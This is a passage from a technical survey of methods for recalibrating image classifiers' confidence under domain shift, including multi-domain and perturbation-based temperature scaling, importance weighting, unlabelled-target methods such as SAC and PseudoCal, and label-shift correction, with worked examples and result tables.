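| Training styles | 10.5% | 16.9% |
| Other styles, one pooled T | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Other styles, nearest group | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Other styles, regression | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Target style (oracle) | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The pooled temperature alone closed 56% of the gap between the training-style temperature and the oracle on Office-Home, and 61% on DomainNet. Most of the gain therefore came from using more varied images. Grouping them added a little on one dataset and nothing on the other. The regression did worse than the pooled temperature on DomainNet, perhaps because nine group averages are too few to fit a function of hundreds of features.

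Pooling can also make calibration worse than fitting the temperature on the training style, as it did in 3 of the 12 Office-Home pairs. When the network was trained on product pictures and tested on photographs, pooling raised ECE from 7.2% to 10.8%. The pooled temperature was probably too high in this pair, because the calibration styles were art and clip art, on which the network was probably less accurate than on photographs.

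Gong and colleagues give a bound that shows when borrowed labels can work. Suppose that the probability of each label given an image is the same everywhere, and let w(x) = p_target(x) / p_cal(x) compare how common an image is in the target and calibration domains. For any temperature,

| loss on calibration domains − loss on target | ≤ √( Var(w) · mean of loss² )

with the variance and the mean taken over the calibration domains. If half the calibration images are foggy and 80% of the target images are, w is 1.6 for foggy images and 0.4 for clear ones, and its variance is 0.36. If only 5% of the calibration images are foggy and all the target images are, the variance is 19. With no fog in the calibration set, the bound guarantees nothing.

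Gong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They ordered the styles by realism and found the lowest errors for those in the middle, such as art and sketches, which have neighbours on both sides.

### Multi-domain temperature scaling

Multi-domain temperature scaling (MD-TS), by Yu and colleagues, also predicts a temperature from image features, but its regression uses every calibration image instead of a few group averages. It needs labelled images from K known domains, with each image's domain recorded.

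1. Fit an ordinary temperature T̂ₖ on each known domain k.
2. Compute the feature vector Ψ(x) of every calibration image and pair it with the temperature of its domain.
3. Fit a linear regression by choosing the weights θ that minimise the sum of (Ψ(x)·θ − T̂ₖ)² over all the images.
4. For a new image, compute T = Ψ(x)·θ and divide the logits by it.

Only step 1 uses labels, and step 4 does not require knowing the new image's domain. The predicted class stays the same as long as T is positive. The linear formula does not guarantee this for very unusual images, so an implementation should set a positive minimum for T. Because different images get different temperatures, the method can change how they rank by confidence.

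Yu and colleagues compared MD-TS with the fair baseline, a single temperature fitted on the same labelled domains. The table gives the average ECE per unseen domain on ImageNet-C for two splits of the severities. The known domains are clean images and severities 1 and 5 in the first split, and clean images and severities 1 to 4 in the second, where the method must extrapolate to stronger corruption. EfficientNet is another family of convolutional networks.

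| Network | Severities 2–4: no scaling | Pooled T | MD-TS | Severity 5: no scaling | Pooled T | MD-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.5% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| BiT | 6.3% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| ViT-Base | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 6.2% |

MD-TS had a lower ECE than the pooled temperature in all eight comparisons. The differences at severities 2 to 4 look small partly because binning inflates ECE. Yu and colleagues used 100 bins and 10,000 images per domain, from 200 of the ImageNet classes, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of roughly 2% to 3%. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't use bins and has much less of this bias. For the ResNet-50, this gap averaged 5.2 points without scaling, 4.0 with the pooled temperature and 1.7 with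 MD-TS.

The gains were largest on RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of microscope images of cells from different experiments. With four known experiments and 14 unseen ones, the ResNet-50's average ECE was 26.2% without scaling, 13.8% with the pooled temperature and 5.3% with MD-TS. Isotonic regression fitted on the same images gave 9.0%. On GLDv2, a set of landmark photographs divided among many data holders, MD-TS lowered ECE only from 10.8% to 9.8%.

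MD-TS beat the pooled temperature on more than half of the domains in each dataset and did slightly worse on the others. Its large gains came on domains where the pooled temperature left an ECE above 8%. More flexible regressions hardly helped. On RxRx1, the best of four alternatives lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 5.3% to 5.0%.

### New domains outside the known ones

At severity 5, the EfficientNet was better calibrated with no scaling (6.4%) than with MD-TS (8.3%). Yu and colleagues suggest that its training, which included heavily altered images, had already made it robust to strong corruption. The network was also underconfident on mild corruptions, so the fitted temperatures were probably below 1, which would have sharpened its predictions and worsened calibration on severe corruptions.

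Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far a learned recalibration is from the best one for a new domain. The bound adds four quantities:

- the recalibration's average error on the known domains, with weights that make their mixture as similar as possible to the new domain,
- half the remaining distance between that mixture and the new domain,
- a term that is large if no single recalibration suits both,
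- a term for the finite number of images, which shrinks as images and domains are added.

Labelled images from the known domains can reduce the first and last terms. They can't bring a distant domain closer.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, criticise both feature-based methods for helping less when the new domain is far from the calibration domains. Their alternative describes an image's style by the averages and standard deviations of a network's early features. It gives each calibration image the style of another, then chooses a single T using likelihood plus a penalty for differences between the predictions on the original and altered versions. A second penalty applies to differences in predictions when the content changes within a class.

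An experiment on a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches motivated the method. The classifier was most overconfident on images whose predictions changed most when their style changed. Choi and colleagues report lower calibration error than the earlier methods, with larger gains for larger shifts. But the method still gives every image the same temperature, so it can't remove the conflict between clean and shifted images.

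### Calibration across domains and accuracy on new ones

A classifier calibrated on each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them, because if its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in every domain, they are right 80% of the time in the mixture. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, ask whether such a classifier is also more accurate on domains outside the mixture. If patients given a 0.9 probability of illness are ill in 85% of cases at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier may be using something whose link to the illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

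Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on normally distributed data must give zero weight to all such unstable features if it is calibrated on more than twice as many domains as there are unstable features and the domains are sufficiently varied. They describe this theory as motivation for their practical methods, not a full justification.

One of these methods is a robust isotonic regression that minimises the squared error on the worst domain instead of the pooled error. With two classes, isotonic regression can change accuracy by moving the threshold where the prediction switches. On satellite images of land use, the robust version raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 37.2%, while the pooled version reached 33.1%. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, both versions reached 71.2%, compared with 66.7% without recalibration, but the results varied by many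 points between training runs. Fine-tuning the network's top layers with a calibration penalty for each domain was more accurate on both datasets, at 44.2% and 75.8%.

These are gains in accuracy, so they don't show that ECE fell on the unseen domains, but they support using ECE on each known domain to choose between networks. Across 300 networks trained on coloured digits, where the link between colour and digit reverses in the test set, average ECE on the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the test domain.

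### Perturbing the calibration images

Engineers who have only clean labelled images can still create shifted ones. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) add random noise to every pixel of the calibration images, keep the labels, and fit an ordinary calibrator on the noisy images.

The algorithm chooses noise strengths by their effect on accuracy. It sets ten evenly spaced accuracy targets, from chance up to the network's accuracy on clean images. For a CIFAR-10 network with 91% accuracy, the targets are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%. For each target, a numerical search finds the noise variance that gives this accuracy. The calibration set is the union of the ten noisy copies.

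Tomani and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed images, and ImageNet networks on the usual corruptions. The calibration set contained none of these perturbations. The table averages their results over four CIFAR-10 and seven ImageNet networks.

| Calibrator | Fitted on | CIFAR-10: ECE | Brier | ImageNet: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.3% | 0.671 | 11.3% | 0.663 |
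| Temperature scaling | clean | 15.9% | 0.627 | 7.5% | 0.651 |
| Temperature scaling | perturbed | 9.5% | 0.600 | 6.2% | 0.649 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | clean | 15.2% | 0.624 | 6.3% | 0.648 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | perturbed | 9.9% | 0.601 | 4.6% | 0.645 |
| Isotonic regression | clean | 17.5% | 0.644 | 13.9% | 0.688 |
| Isotonic regression | perturbed | 7.7% | 0.621 | 4.9% | 0.638 |

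The ECE figures probably overstate the benefit of fitting the temperature on perturbed images. For each kind of perturbation, Tomani and colleagues pooled ten strengths, including unperturbed images, before computing ECE, so overconfidence at some strengths could cancel underconfidence at others. Fitting on perturbed images lowered the Brier score, which avoids this problem, by 0.027 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.002 on ImageNet.

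Tomani and colleagues' results also varied between ImageNet networks. For VGG19, an older convolutional network, the perturbed calibration set raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 4.5% to 9.3%. For ResNet-50, it made almost no difference. The VGG19 result is an exception to their statement that perturbed calibration sets did better for all architectures.

The accuracy targets may partly explain the weaker ImageNet results. Half the perturbed CIFAR-10 calibration set has an accuracy below about 50%, and most of the CIFAR-10 test perturbations grow until accuracy is near chance. The ImageNet corruptions are often milder. Even at their strongest, brightness left accuracy at 57% and fog at 41%. A temperature fitted on images harder than the test images will be too high.

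Tomani and colleagues also tried replacing the noise with the four validation corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. For a CIFAR-10 VGG19, temperature scaling had an ECE of 10.2% when tuned on these corruptions, 5.3% when tuned on the noise and 15.8% when tuned on clean images. They take this as evidence that their noise represents shifts in general, but the wide range of accuracies in the noisy set may matter as much as the kind of noise.

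The ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet served as a natural shift. Calibrating on perturbed images lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 for every calibrator tested.

Fitting a calibration method on perturbed images can remove its benefit on clean ones. Ordinary and ensemble temperature scaling fitted this way had about the same ECE on clean ImageNet images as the unscaled network. Isotonic regression stayed about as well calibrated on clean images as standard methods, probably because it can correct low confidences strongly and high ones only a little. But it can change predicted classes, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell substantially when the calibration set was small. Tomani and colleagues therefore recommend it only when the calibration set is large enough and some change in accuracy is acceptable.

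Later work gives reasons for caution about all these results. Choi and colleagues found that the perturbation method depends heavily on the strength of the noise. In a 2025 comparison on realistic shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that recent methods designed for shift did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones. Results also vary among newer networks. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration under severe shift most clearly harmed EVA but barely affected the Swin Transformer. A gain measured on a ResNet in 2020 needs to be retested on such networks before anyone relies on it there.

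### Which method to choose

The choice depends on which labelled images are available and on what engineers are willing to assume about future ones.

| Labelled images available | Method | Assumption about future images | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the target domain | Refit T, one per source | They resemble the labelled target images | Confidence and accuracy diverge on a fresh labelled sample |
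| From several other domains | One pooled T, or MD-TS if it does better on held-out domains | They resemble a mixture of the known domains | A held-out domain has a higher ECE than without scaling, or predicted temperatures fall outside the range of the fitted ones |
| Clean images only | Perturbed calibration set | They cover a range of difficulty similar to the noisy copies | Clean or mildly shifted images become underconfident |

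Any of these methods can be checked on a small labelled sample from the new domain. With 100 images and an accuracy near 70%, a gap of more than about 9 points (two standard deviations) between mean confidence and accuracy is strong evidence of failure, though a smaller gap doesn't prove success. If the method has failed, the same 100 images are enough to refit the temperature.

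## Recalibrating with unlabelled images from the new domain

A hospital that installs a new scanner soon has thousands of images from it, but may wait months for confirmed diagnoses. Until then, the hospital can measure how confident the classifier is on the new images but not how often it is right, and calibration depends on both.

Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 3 on every new image. If 70% of its predictions are right, the best temperature is 3.54, as in the earlier camera example. If 90% are right, it is 1.37. The logits are the same in both cases, so the temperature can't be chosen from the unlabelled images alone. Every method in the table therefore substitutes an assumption for the unknown accuracy.

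| Method | Data needed besides unlabelled target images | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting (CPCS, TransCal) | Labelled ID images, network features | An image has the same label probabilities in both domains, and the ID data include images like the target's |
| Surrogate matching (SAC) | Labelled ID images and corrupted copies of them | Two sets of images with the same mean confidence need the same temperature |
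| Adaptive calibrator ensemble | Labelled ID images | Mean confidence falls in step with accuracy |
| PseudoCal | None | The network errs on mixtures of two target images much as it errs on single ones |
| Label-shift methods | Labelled ID images | Each class looks the same in both domains |

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives more weight to the labelled ID images that resemble the target images. Let p(x) be the distribution of ID images and q(x) that of target images. Under covariate shift, both domains have the same label probabilities p(y|x). For any loss,

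average loss on the target = Σₓ q(x) Σ_y p(y|x) · loss(x, y)

= Σₓ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · Σ_y p(y|x) · loss(x, y)

= average over ID data of w(x) · loss(x, y), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The first line uses the covariate-shift assumption. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires that every kind of target image also occurs in the ID data. The last line needs labels only for ID images, so engineers can fit a temperature for the target without target labels. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, proposed using such weights to adapt existing calibration methods.

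The weights can make the fit very unstable. Suppose a calibration set has 100 clear images and one foggy image, while half the target images are foggy. The foggy image gets a weight of 50.5 and each clear image 0.505, so the foggy image counts as much as all the clear ones combined.

Suppose the clear images have margin 4 and accuracy 0.90, and foggy images in general have margin 3 and accuracy 0.70. The right temperature for the target is 2.39. But the fitted temperature depends on whether the network correctly classifies the one foggy calibration image. If it does, the weighted likelihood fit gives T = 1.24. If it doesn't, the fit gives T ≈ 62, which lowers the confidence to almost 0.5 on every image.

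Enlarging the set improves the fit slowly. With 1,000 clear images and ten foggy ones, and seven of the foggy ones classified correctly, the fitted temperature T is 2.39. One more error among the foggy images raises T to 2.92, and one fewer lowers it to 1.97. One more or fewer error among the clear images changes T by less than 0.01. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)² / Σw², these 1,010 weighted images carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones.

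### CPCS

In practice nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so the weights are estimates too. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, get them from a discriminator, a classifier that guesses whether an image comes from the ID data or the target. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both and gives probability g(x) to "ID", then

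g(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so w(x) = 1 / g(x) − 1

When g is small, a tiny error in it can change the weight substantially. The weight is 99 at g = 0.01 and 49 at g = 0.02. Park and colleagues show that if no weight exceeds U, the mean squared error in the weights is at most (1 + U)⁴ times the discriminator's, which is a factor of 14,641 for U = 10.

Their method, usually called CPCS, tries to keep the weights small:

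1. Train extra layers on the network's features, so that they predict the ID labels well but a discriminator can hardly tell ID images from target images.
2. Freeze these layers, train a new discriminator on their output, and calibrate it with its own temperature.
3. Convert the discriminator's probabilities into weights.
4. Fit T on the labelled ID images by minimising the weighted Brier score.

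In the experiments, the extra layers only supply a confidence for the original network's chosen class, so accuracy does not change. If the new features from the first step no longer capture the fog, the later steps may treat clear and foggy images alike, although the network is right less often on the foggy ones. The covariate-shift assumption can then fail for the features even if it holds for the images.

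Park and colleagues tested CPCS on handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), house numbers (SVHN) and office objects (product pictures from Amazon and photographs from a DSLR camera). The table gives ECE on the target, averaged over ten runs. "Weighting only" leaves out the first step.

| Trained on → tested on | No scaling | Temperature scaling | Weighting only | CPCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
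| MNIST → USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

CPCS had a lower average ECE than temperature scaling in all five rows, but two of the comparisons are weak. From MNIST to SVHN, its average ECE was only 1.7 points lower, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs. Park and colleagues found that most weights were close to zero here, so the fit depended on a few relevant images. From DSLR to Amazon, temperature scaling performed unusually badly. The DSLR calibration set had only 74 images, and the network probably classified nearly all of them correctly, which would have pushed the standard temperature towards zero.

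With no shift (MNIST to MNIST), the two methods were almost equal, at 0.21% for CPCS and 0.18% for temperature scaling. The results table doesn't include an oracle temperature, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain CPCS achieved.

### TransCal

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, also use a discriminator, but their method, TransCal, minimises weighted ECE. They argue that the Brier score mixes calibration with refinement. This is a weak reason to change the objective when fitting a single temperature T, because T doesn't change the refinement of the full probability vector. Their other two changes address the errors in the weights more directly.

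The first is meant to reduce bias, the systematic error that wrong weights cause. As in CPCS, the bound on this error grows with the fourth power of the largest weight. TransCal therefore raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the weights 50.5 and 0.505 become 7.1 and 0.71, and the single foggy image's share of the total weight falls from half to 9%.

If the original weights were correct, shrinking them makes them represent a target with too little fog, and at λ = 0 the method does not use the target at all. TransCal chooses λ and T together by minimising the estimated calibration error. This favours a λ that gives a low estimate, which may not be an accurate one.

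The second change reduces variance, the random error from having few influential images. It uses a control variate, a quantity whose true mean is known. Suppose u is an estimate of the calibration error and t is another average from the same images, with known mean τ. The adjusted estimate is

u* = u + η(t − τ), with η = −Cov(u, t) / Var(t)

The true mean of the weights is 1. If they average 1.2 in a sample, the sample probably contains too many heavily weighted images, and u is probably too high if those images have large errors. The adjustment subtracts the expected excess. With the best η, the fraction of variance removed equals the squared correlation between u and t, so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64%. TransCal then makes a second adjustment of the same kind, using whether each ID prediction is correct.

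Wang and colleagues tested TransCal on networks adapted to the target domain by training on its unlabelled images. They found that this training raised accuracy but worsened calibration. The table gives average ECE over nine Office-Home pairs for one adaptation method, CDAN.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 26.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 16.8% |
| CPCS | 19.8% |
| TransCal without the power λ | 14.5% |
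| TransCal without control variates | 18.6% |
| TransCal | 13.5% |
| Oracle temperature | 6.2% |

TransCal closed 31% of the gap between the standard temperature and the oracle. Without the control variates, it did worse than temperature scaling, so reducing variance mattered more than shrinking the weights. With another adaptation method, MDD, TransCal lowered average ECE over six pairs from 17.5% to 11.6%, about half the way to the oracle's 6.1%.

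### Surrogate matching

Salvador and colleagues avoid estimating weights. Their surrogate adaptive calibration (SAC) looks for a labelled set on which the network is about as confident as on the target:

1. Make five copies of the labelled calibration set, pixelated at increasing strengths, and keep the clean set as a sixth.
2. Fit a temperature on each set by negative log-likelihood, and record the unscaled network's mean confidence there.
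3. Compute the unscaled network's mean confidence on the unlabelled target images.
4. Use the temperature from the set whose mean confidence is closest.

The first two steps happen once, before any target images arrive. After that, the method needs only an average over the target images, and Salvador and colleagues got similar results when they used 100 of them. A simpler version, surrogate temperature scaling (STS), fits one temperature on all six sets together. STS ignores the target images, so it belongs with the previous section's methods, which calibrate on artificially corrupted images, but comparing it with the full method shows how much the matching adds.

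Matching mean confidence assumes that the target images and the surrogate set have the same accuracy. Suppose the target images have margin 3 and accuracy 0.70, and a pixelated surrogate set has margin 3 but accuracy 0.80. Their mean confidences match exactly, and the temperature fitted on the pixelated set is 2.16. This temperature gives the target images a confidence of 0.80, ten percentage points above their accuracy.

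Salvador and colleagues compared their methods with CPCS and TransCal. The ImageNet columns use a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary ImageNet images, while the other two columns use networks adapted to the new domain. VisDA has 12 classes, and its domain shifts from rendered 3D models to photographs.

| Method | ImageNet-V2, hardest version | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home, average of 12 pairs | VisDA, average of 6 networks |
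|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4.8% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |
| CPCS | 5.3% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| TransCal | 12.3% | 52.2% | 11.3% | 27.2% |
| SAC | 4.4% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 17.2% |
| STS | 4.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

On ImageNet-Sketch, both weighting methods were much worse than no scaling, which had an ECE of 22.3%. They also often gave poor results on corrupted images. Salvador and colleagues attribute this to bad weights, because the corrupted images differ greatly from the clean images the network was trained on. Bad weights are probably the cause on ImageNet-Sketch too. If a discriminator can identify nearly every sketch, hardly any photograph is a useful stand-in for one. Engineers can check the discriminator's accuracy without labels, and they should not use the weights if it is almost always right.

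TransCal had the lowest average ECE on Office-Home, but on VisDA its ECE was higher than that of temperature scaling for all six networks, contrary to the original results. For a network adapted with MDD, Wang and colleagues report that TransCal lowered ECE on VisDA from 29.1% to 16.1%, while Salvador and colleagues found that it rose from 24.6% to 25.9%. Salvador and colleagues' later study tested on target images that the network had not seen during adaptation, which may explain part of the difference. The gain from TransCal therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

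SAC worked well on sketches but not on Office-Home. For the three networks trained on art, its ECE matched temperature scaling's to two decimal places, so it almost certainly chose the clean set each time. Its ECE on clip art was 28.1%. The network's confidence on clip art must have been closer to its confidence on clean art than on any pixelated copy, although its accuracy was far lower than on clean art. STS had a lower ECE than SAC on all three pairs with clip art as the target, perhaps because its temperature doesn't depend on the network's confidence on the target images.

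### The adaptive calibrator ensemble

*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, by Zou, Deng and Zheng, also uses mean confidence but doesn't corrupt any images. It defines a dataset's difficulty as the ratio of wrong to right predictions. A calibrator fitted on an easy dataset works poorly on a harder one, so the method fits two calibrators and mixes them.

The easy set is the ordinary ID calibration set. The hard set contains all the ID images that the network misclassified, plus a random sample of one tenth as many correctly classified ones. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, this gave about 5,350 errors and 535 correct predictions, an accuracy of 9%. The mixing weight is

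α = mean confidence on the target / mean confidence on the easy set

For temperature scaling, mixing the two sets of scaled logits is the same as using one temperature given by

1/T = α / T_easy + (1 − α) / T_hard

Suppose T_easy is 1.25, T_hard is 2.5, and mean confidence falls from 0.80 on the ID images to 0.60 on the target. Then α is 0.75 and 1/T is 0.70, so T is 1.43. On ID images α is close to 1, so T stays near the standard temperature.

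The table gives ECE for the ResNet-152.

| Test images | No scaling | Temperature scaling | With the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, hardest version | 9.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6% | 15.8% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 17.9% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

On sketches, the improvement is almost the same as SAC's on a ResNet-50. This makes sense because both methods raise the temperature when mean confidence falls.

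The ensemble's clearest advantage is on clean images. Its ECE on them was 2.0%, the same as with the standard temperature, while a temperature fitted on images with added noise, following Tomani and colleagues, gave 5.8%. A method that adapts to the target can avoid the worse calibration on ID images that comes from always using a higher temperature. Zou and colleagues found that batches of at least 64 target images were enough to estimate α. But the images in a batch need to come from the same domain, because a mixed batch gets a single compromise temperature.

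The ensemble also works with other calibrators. The gains were larger for one that fits a smooth curve to the confidences, lowering its ECE from 19.6% to 6.9% on sketches and from 45.4% to 31.1% on ImageNet-A.

The assumption fails on ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because networks get them wrong, often with high confidence. If confidence falls by a quarter while accuracy falls by nine tenths, α is still 0.75 and the temperature stays far too close to the standard one. Zou and colleagues compared their α with the best value on a fine grid, chosen using the test labels. The two values were close on ImageNet-V2 but further apart on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. They warn that the method may also fail on adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to fool a network.

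The number of classes is another limit. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so no temperature can match an accuracy of 9%, and fitting on the hard set pushes T towards infinity. A two-class task would need a hard set with an accuracy of at least 50%. For CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues chose a hard-set accuracy of 10%, the level of random guessing.

### Building labels from the network's own predictions

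PseudoCal needs no ID images, which matters when a hospital receives a finished network but may not have access to the patient data used to develop it. The network's own predictions on the target images can't simply serve as labels, because every prediction would then count as correct and maximising the likelihood would push T towards 0.

*PseudoCal* creates errors by mixing images:

1. Run the network on the target images and record the predicted classes.
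2. Pair up images with different predicted classes, and blend each pair pixel by pixel in a fixed ratio, say 65% of one and 35% of the other.
3. Label each blend with the predicted class of the image that has the larger share.
4. Run the network on the blends and fit T to their logits and labels.
5. Use this T on the real target images.

A blend of 65% "cat" and 35% "dog" counts as correct if the classifier still predicts "cat", and as an error otherwise. The justification is the cluster assumption that images of one class form dense groups and the boundaries between classes run through sparse regions. Under this assumption, the classifier is usually right about images far from a boundary, whose blends tend to keep their class, and often wrong about images near one, whose blends tend to switch class. If confidence relates to correctness in the same way for the blends as for the real images,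 the best temperature is nearly the same for both.

To see what produces the errors in a simplified case, suppose there are two classes and the logits change linearly as one image fades into another. Blending a "cat" image with margin m₁ and a "dog" image with margin m₂ gives a margin of 0.65m₁ − 0.35m₂ in favour of "cat", so the blend switches to "dog" only if m₂ is more than 1.86 times m₁. The share of errors among the blends therefore depends on how much the margins vary, not on the true labels. If every margin is 3, as in the example that opened this section, no blend switches class, and the fitted temperature goes to zero whether the real accuracy is 70% or 90%.

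Deep networks are not linear, and real margins vary, so the method can still work when the images the network is uncertain about are the ones it gets wrong. It fails when the errors are confident and consistent. If a network places all wolves deep inside its "dog" group, their blends will mostly stay "dog" and count as correct, and T will be too low.

*PseudoCal* covers ten ways of adapting a network to a new domain. It reports a significantly lower average calibration error than seven other methods, and substantial improvements even for a weak network with 30% accuracy on the target. All these networks were adapted using unlabelled target images, so the cluster assumption is more plausible for them than for a network trained without any target images.

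### When the class proportions change

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the class:

w_k = (share of class k in the target) / (share of class k in the ID data)

The derivation is the same as for covariate shift, with classes in place of images. There are only K weights to estimate, which is easy for two classes but harder for 1,000. They also correct a probability directly. With two classes, a calibrated ID probability s for class 1 becomes

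w₁s / (w₁s + w₀(1 − s))

In the earlier example of a chest X-ray classifier, the share of patients with disease falls from half to a tenth, so w₁ is 0.2 and w₀ is 1.8. The formula lowers a predicted disease probability of 0.8 to 0.31.

Without target labels, engineers must first estimate the new class proportions. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes two established approaches. One, the confusion-matrix approach, uses the error rates measured on ID images. Suppose the X-ray classifier flags 90% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, and flags 27% of all patients at the new clinic. If π is the share of the clinic's patients with the disease, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27, so π is 0.10.

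The second approach, expectation maximisation, corrects every image's probabilities using the current estimate of the proportions, then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats both steps until the estimate settles. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which this was the more accurate approach, provided that the probabilities were suitably calibrated first. The full probability vector must be calibrated, not just the confidence.

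Zhang and colleagues' own method, LEIP, relies less on calibration. It first counts the predicted classes of the most confident images, then processes the rest in decreasing order of confidence. For each image, it corrects the probabilities using the current class proportions and adds the resulting class to the count. They report that LEIP estimates class proportions more accurately than expectation maximisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Better estimates should help any recalibration method that uses them, though this comparison doesn't measure how much.

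All these estimates go wrong if the images within each class look different in the new domain. Suppose the new clinic's scanner doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%, while the true share of disease stays at 10%. The classifier then flags 45% of patients, and the same equation gives π = 0.36. The X-ray with a probability of 0.8 would be adjusted to 0.69 instead of 0.31. With many classes, engineers can sometimes detect such a failure because the equations give negative proportions, but here 0.36 is a plausible share of disease.

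LaSCal, which Popordanoska and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses class weights to estimate the calibration error on the target domain without target labels, then chooses the recalibration that minimises this estimate. If the recalibration is a single temperature, it cannot lower the X-ray's probability of disease below 0.5, however high the temperature.

Sun, Song and Hero, in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, correct the probabilities themselves, for tasks with two classes. Their method needs a few target labels, but only to count the classes, so a hospital could use past diagnoses without the matching images. It has two stages:

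1. Recalibrate on plentiful labelled ID data by histogram binning, with equal numbers of images in each bin.
2. Estimate the class weights from the target labels, and apply the formula above to the recalibrated probabilities.

They measure the result by the mean squared difference between the new probability and the true frequency of class 1 among images with the same original score. This difference splits into calibration error and the refinement lost by merging scores into bins. They show that the number of bins should grow in proportion to n^(1/3), where n is the number of images, because more bins preserve more refinement but leave fewer images in each.

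A simulation used 1,000 ID examples and 100 target labels, with the share of class 1 falling from 50% to 10%.

| Recalibration | Calibration part | Refinement lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning on ID data only | 0.0160 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Binning on target data only | 0.0020 | 0.0490 | 0.051 |
| Class correction only | 0.0260 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Binning on ID data, then class correction | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.003 |

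Neither stage was enough alone, because the classifier was miscalibrated even before the class mix changed. Recalibrating from scratch on the target data gave good calibration but lost the most refinement, since 100 examples allow only four or five bins.

Sun and colleagues also show that, as the permitted error shrinks, the two-stage method's need for target labels grows more slowly than that of starting again on the target. By their bounds, reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about 100 times as many target labels with the two-stage method, given enough ID data, and about 1,000 times as many when starting again. They note that estimating the proportions from unlabelled target images gives the same rate, so engineers could use one of the estimates above instead of counting labels. The simulation used a single normally distributed feature and an exact label shift, which is much easier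 than a new hospital where the scanner and the patients change together.

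## Giving each image its own temperature

Methods that use unlabelled target images need a batch from the new domain to choose a temperature. A rule that sets the temperature from each image can work on the first picture from a new camera, and it could handle a mix of old and new images. In the two-camera example, a rule that detects the worse camera's images could give them a temperature of 3.54 and the clean images 1.82, without a record of which camera took each image.

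Such a rule, written T(x), preserves accuracy because it still divides all of an image's logits by one positive number. But it can reorder images by confidence much more freely than a single temperature can.

### How the order changes

With two classes, a single temperature never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, but separate temperatures can. For example, a network may be right more often on clear images than on foggy ones, even though its margin on the clear images is smaller. Separate temperatures can then give a clear image higher confidence than a foggy one.

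| | Image A (clear) | Image B (foggy) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between the two logits | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy on similar images | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Confidence at T = 2 for both | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Right temperature for the image | 1.73 | 4.72 |
| Confidence at that temperature | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Suppose half of all images are like A and half like B, and a human expert has time to check the less confident half. With any single temperature, the expert gets the clear images, and the classifier handles the foggy ones with 70% accuracy. With separate temperatures, the expert gets the foggy images, and the classifier handles the clear ones with 85% accuracy. A bad rule for setting temperatures can instead raise the temperature of images that the network classifies correctly, so that the expert checks those and the errors go unchecked.

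Three methods build such a rule from different signals, and all of them can change refinement as well as calibration.

### Sample-dependent adaptive temperature scaling

A standard temperature above 1 lowers confidence on right and wrong predictions alike. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, instead predict a high temperature for images that the network is likely to get wrong. Their method works on the network's features:

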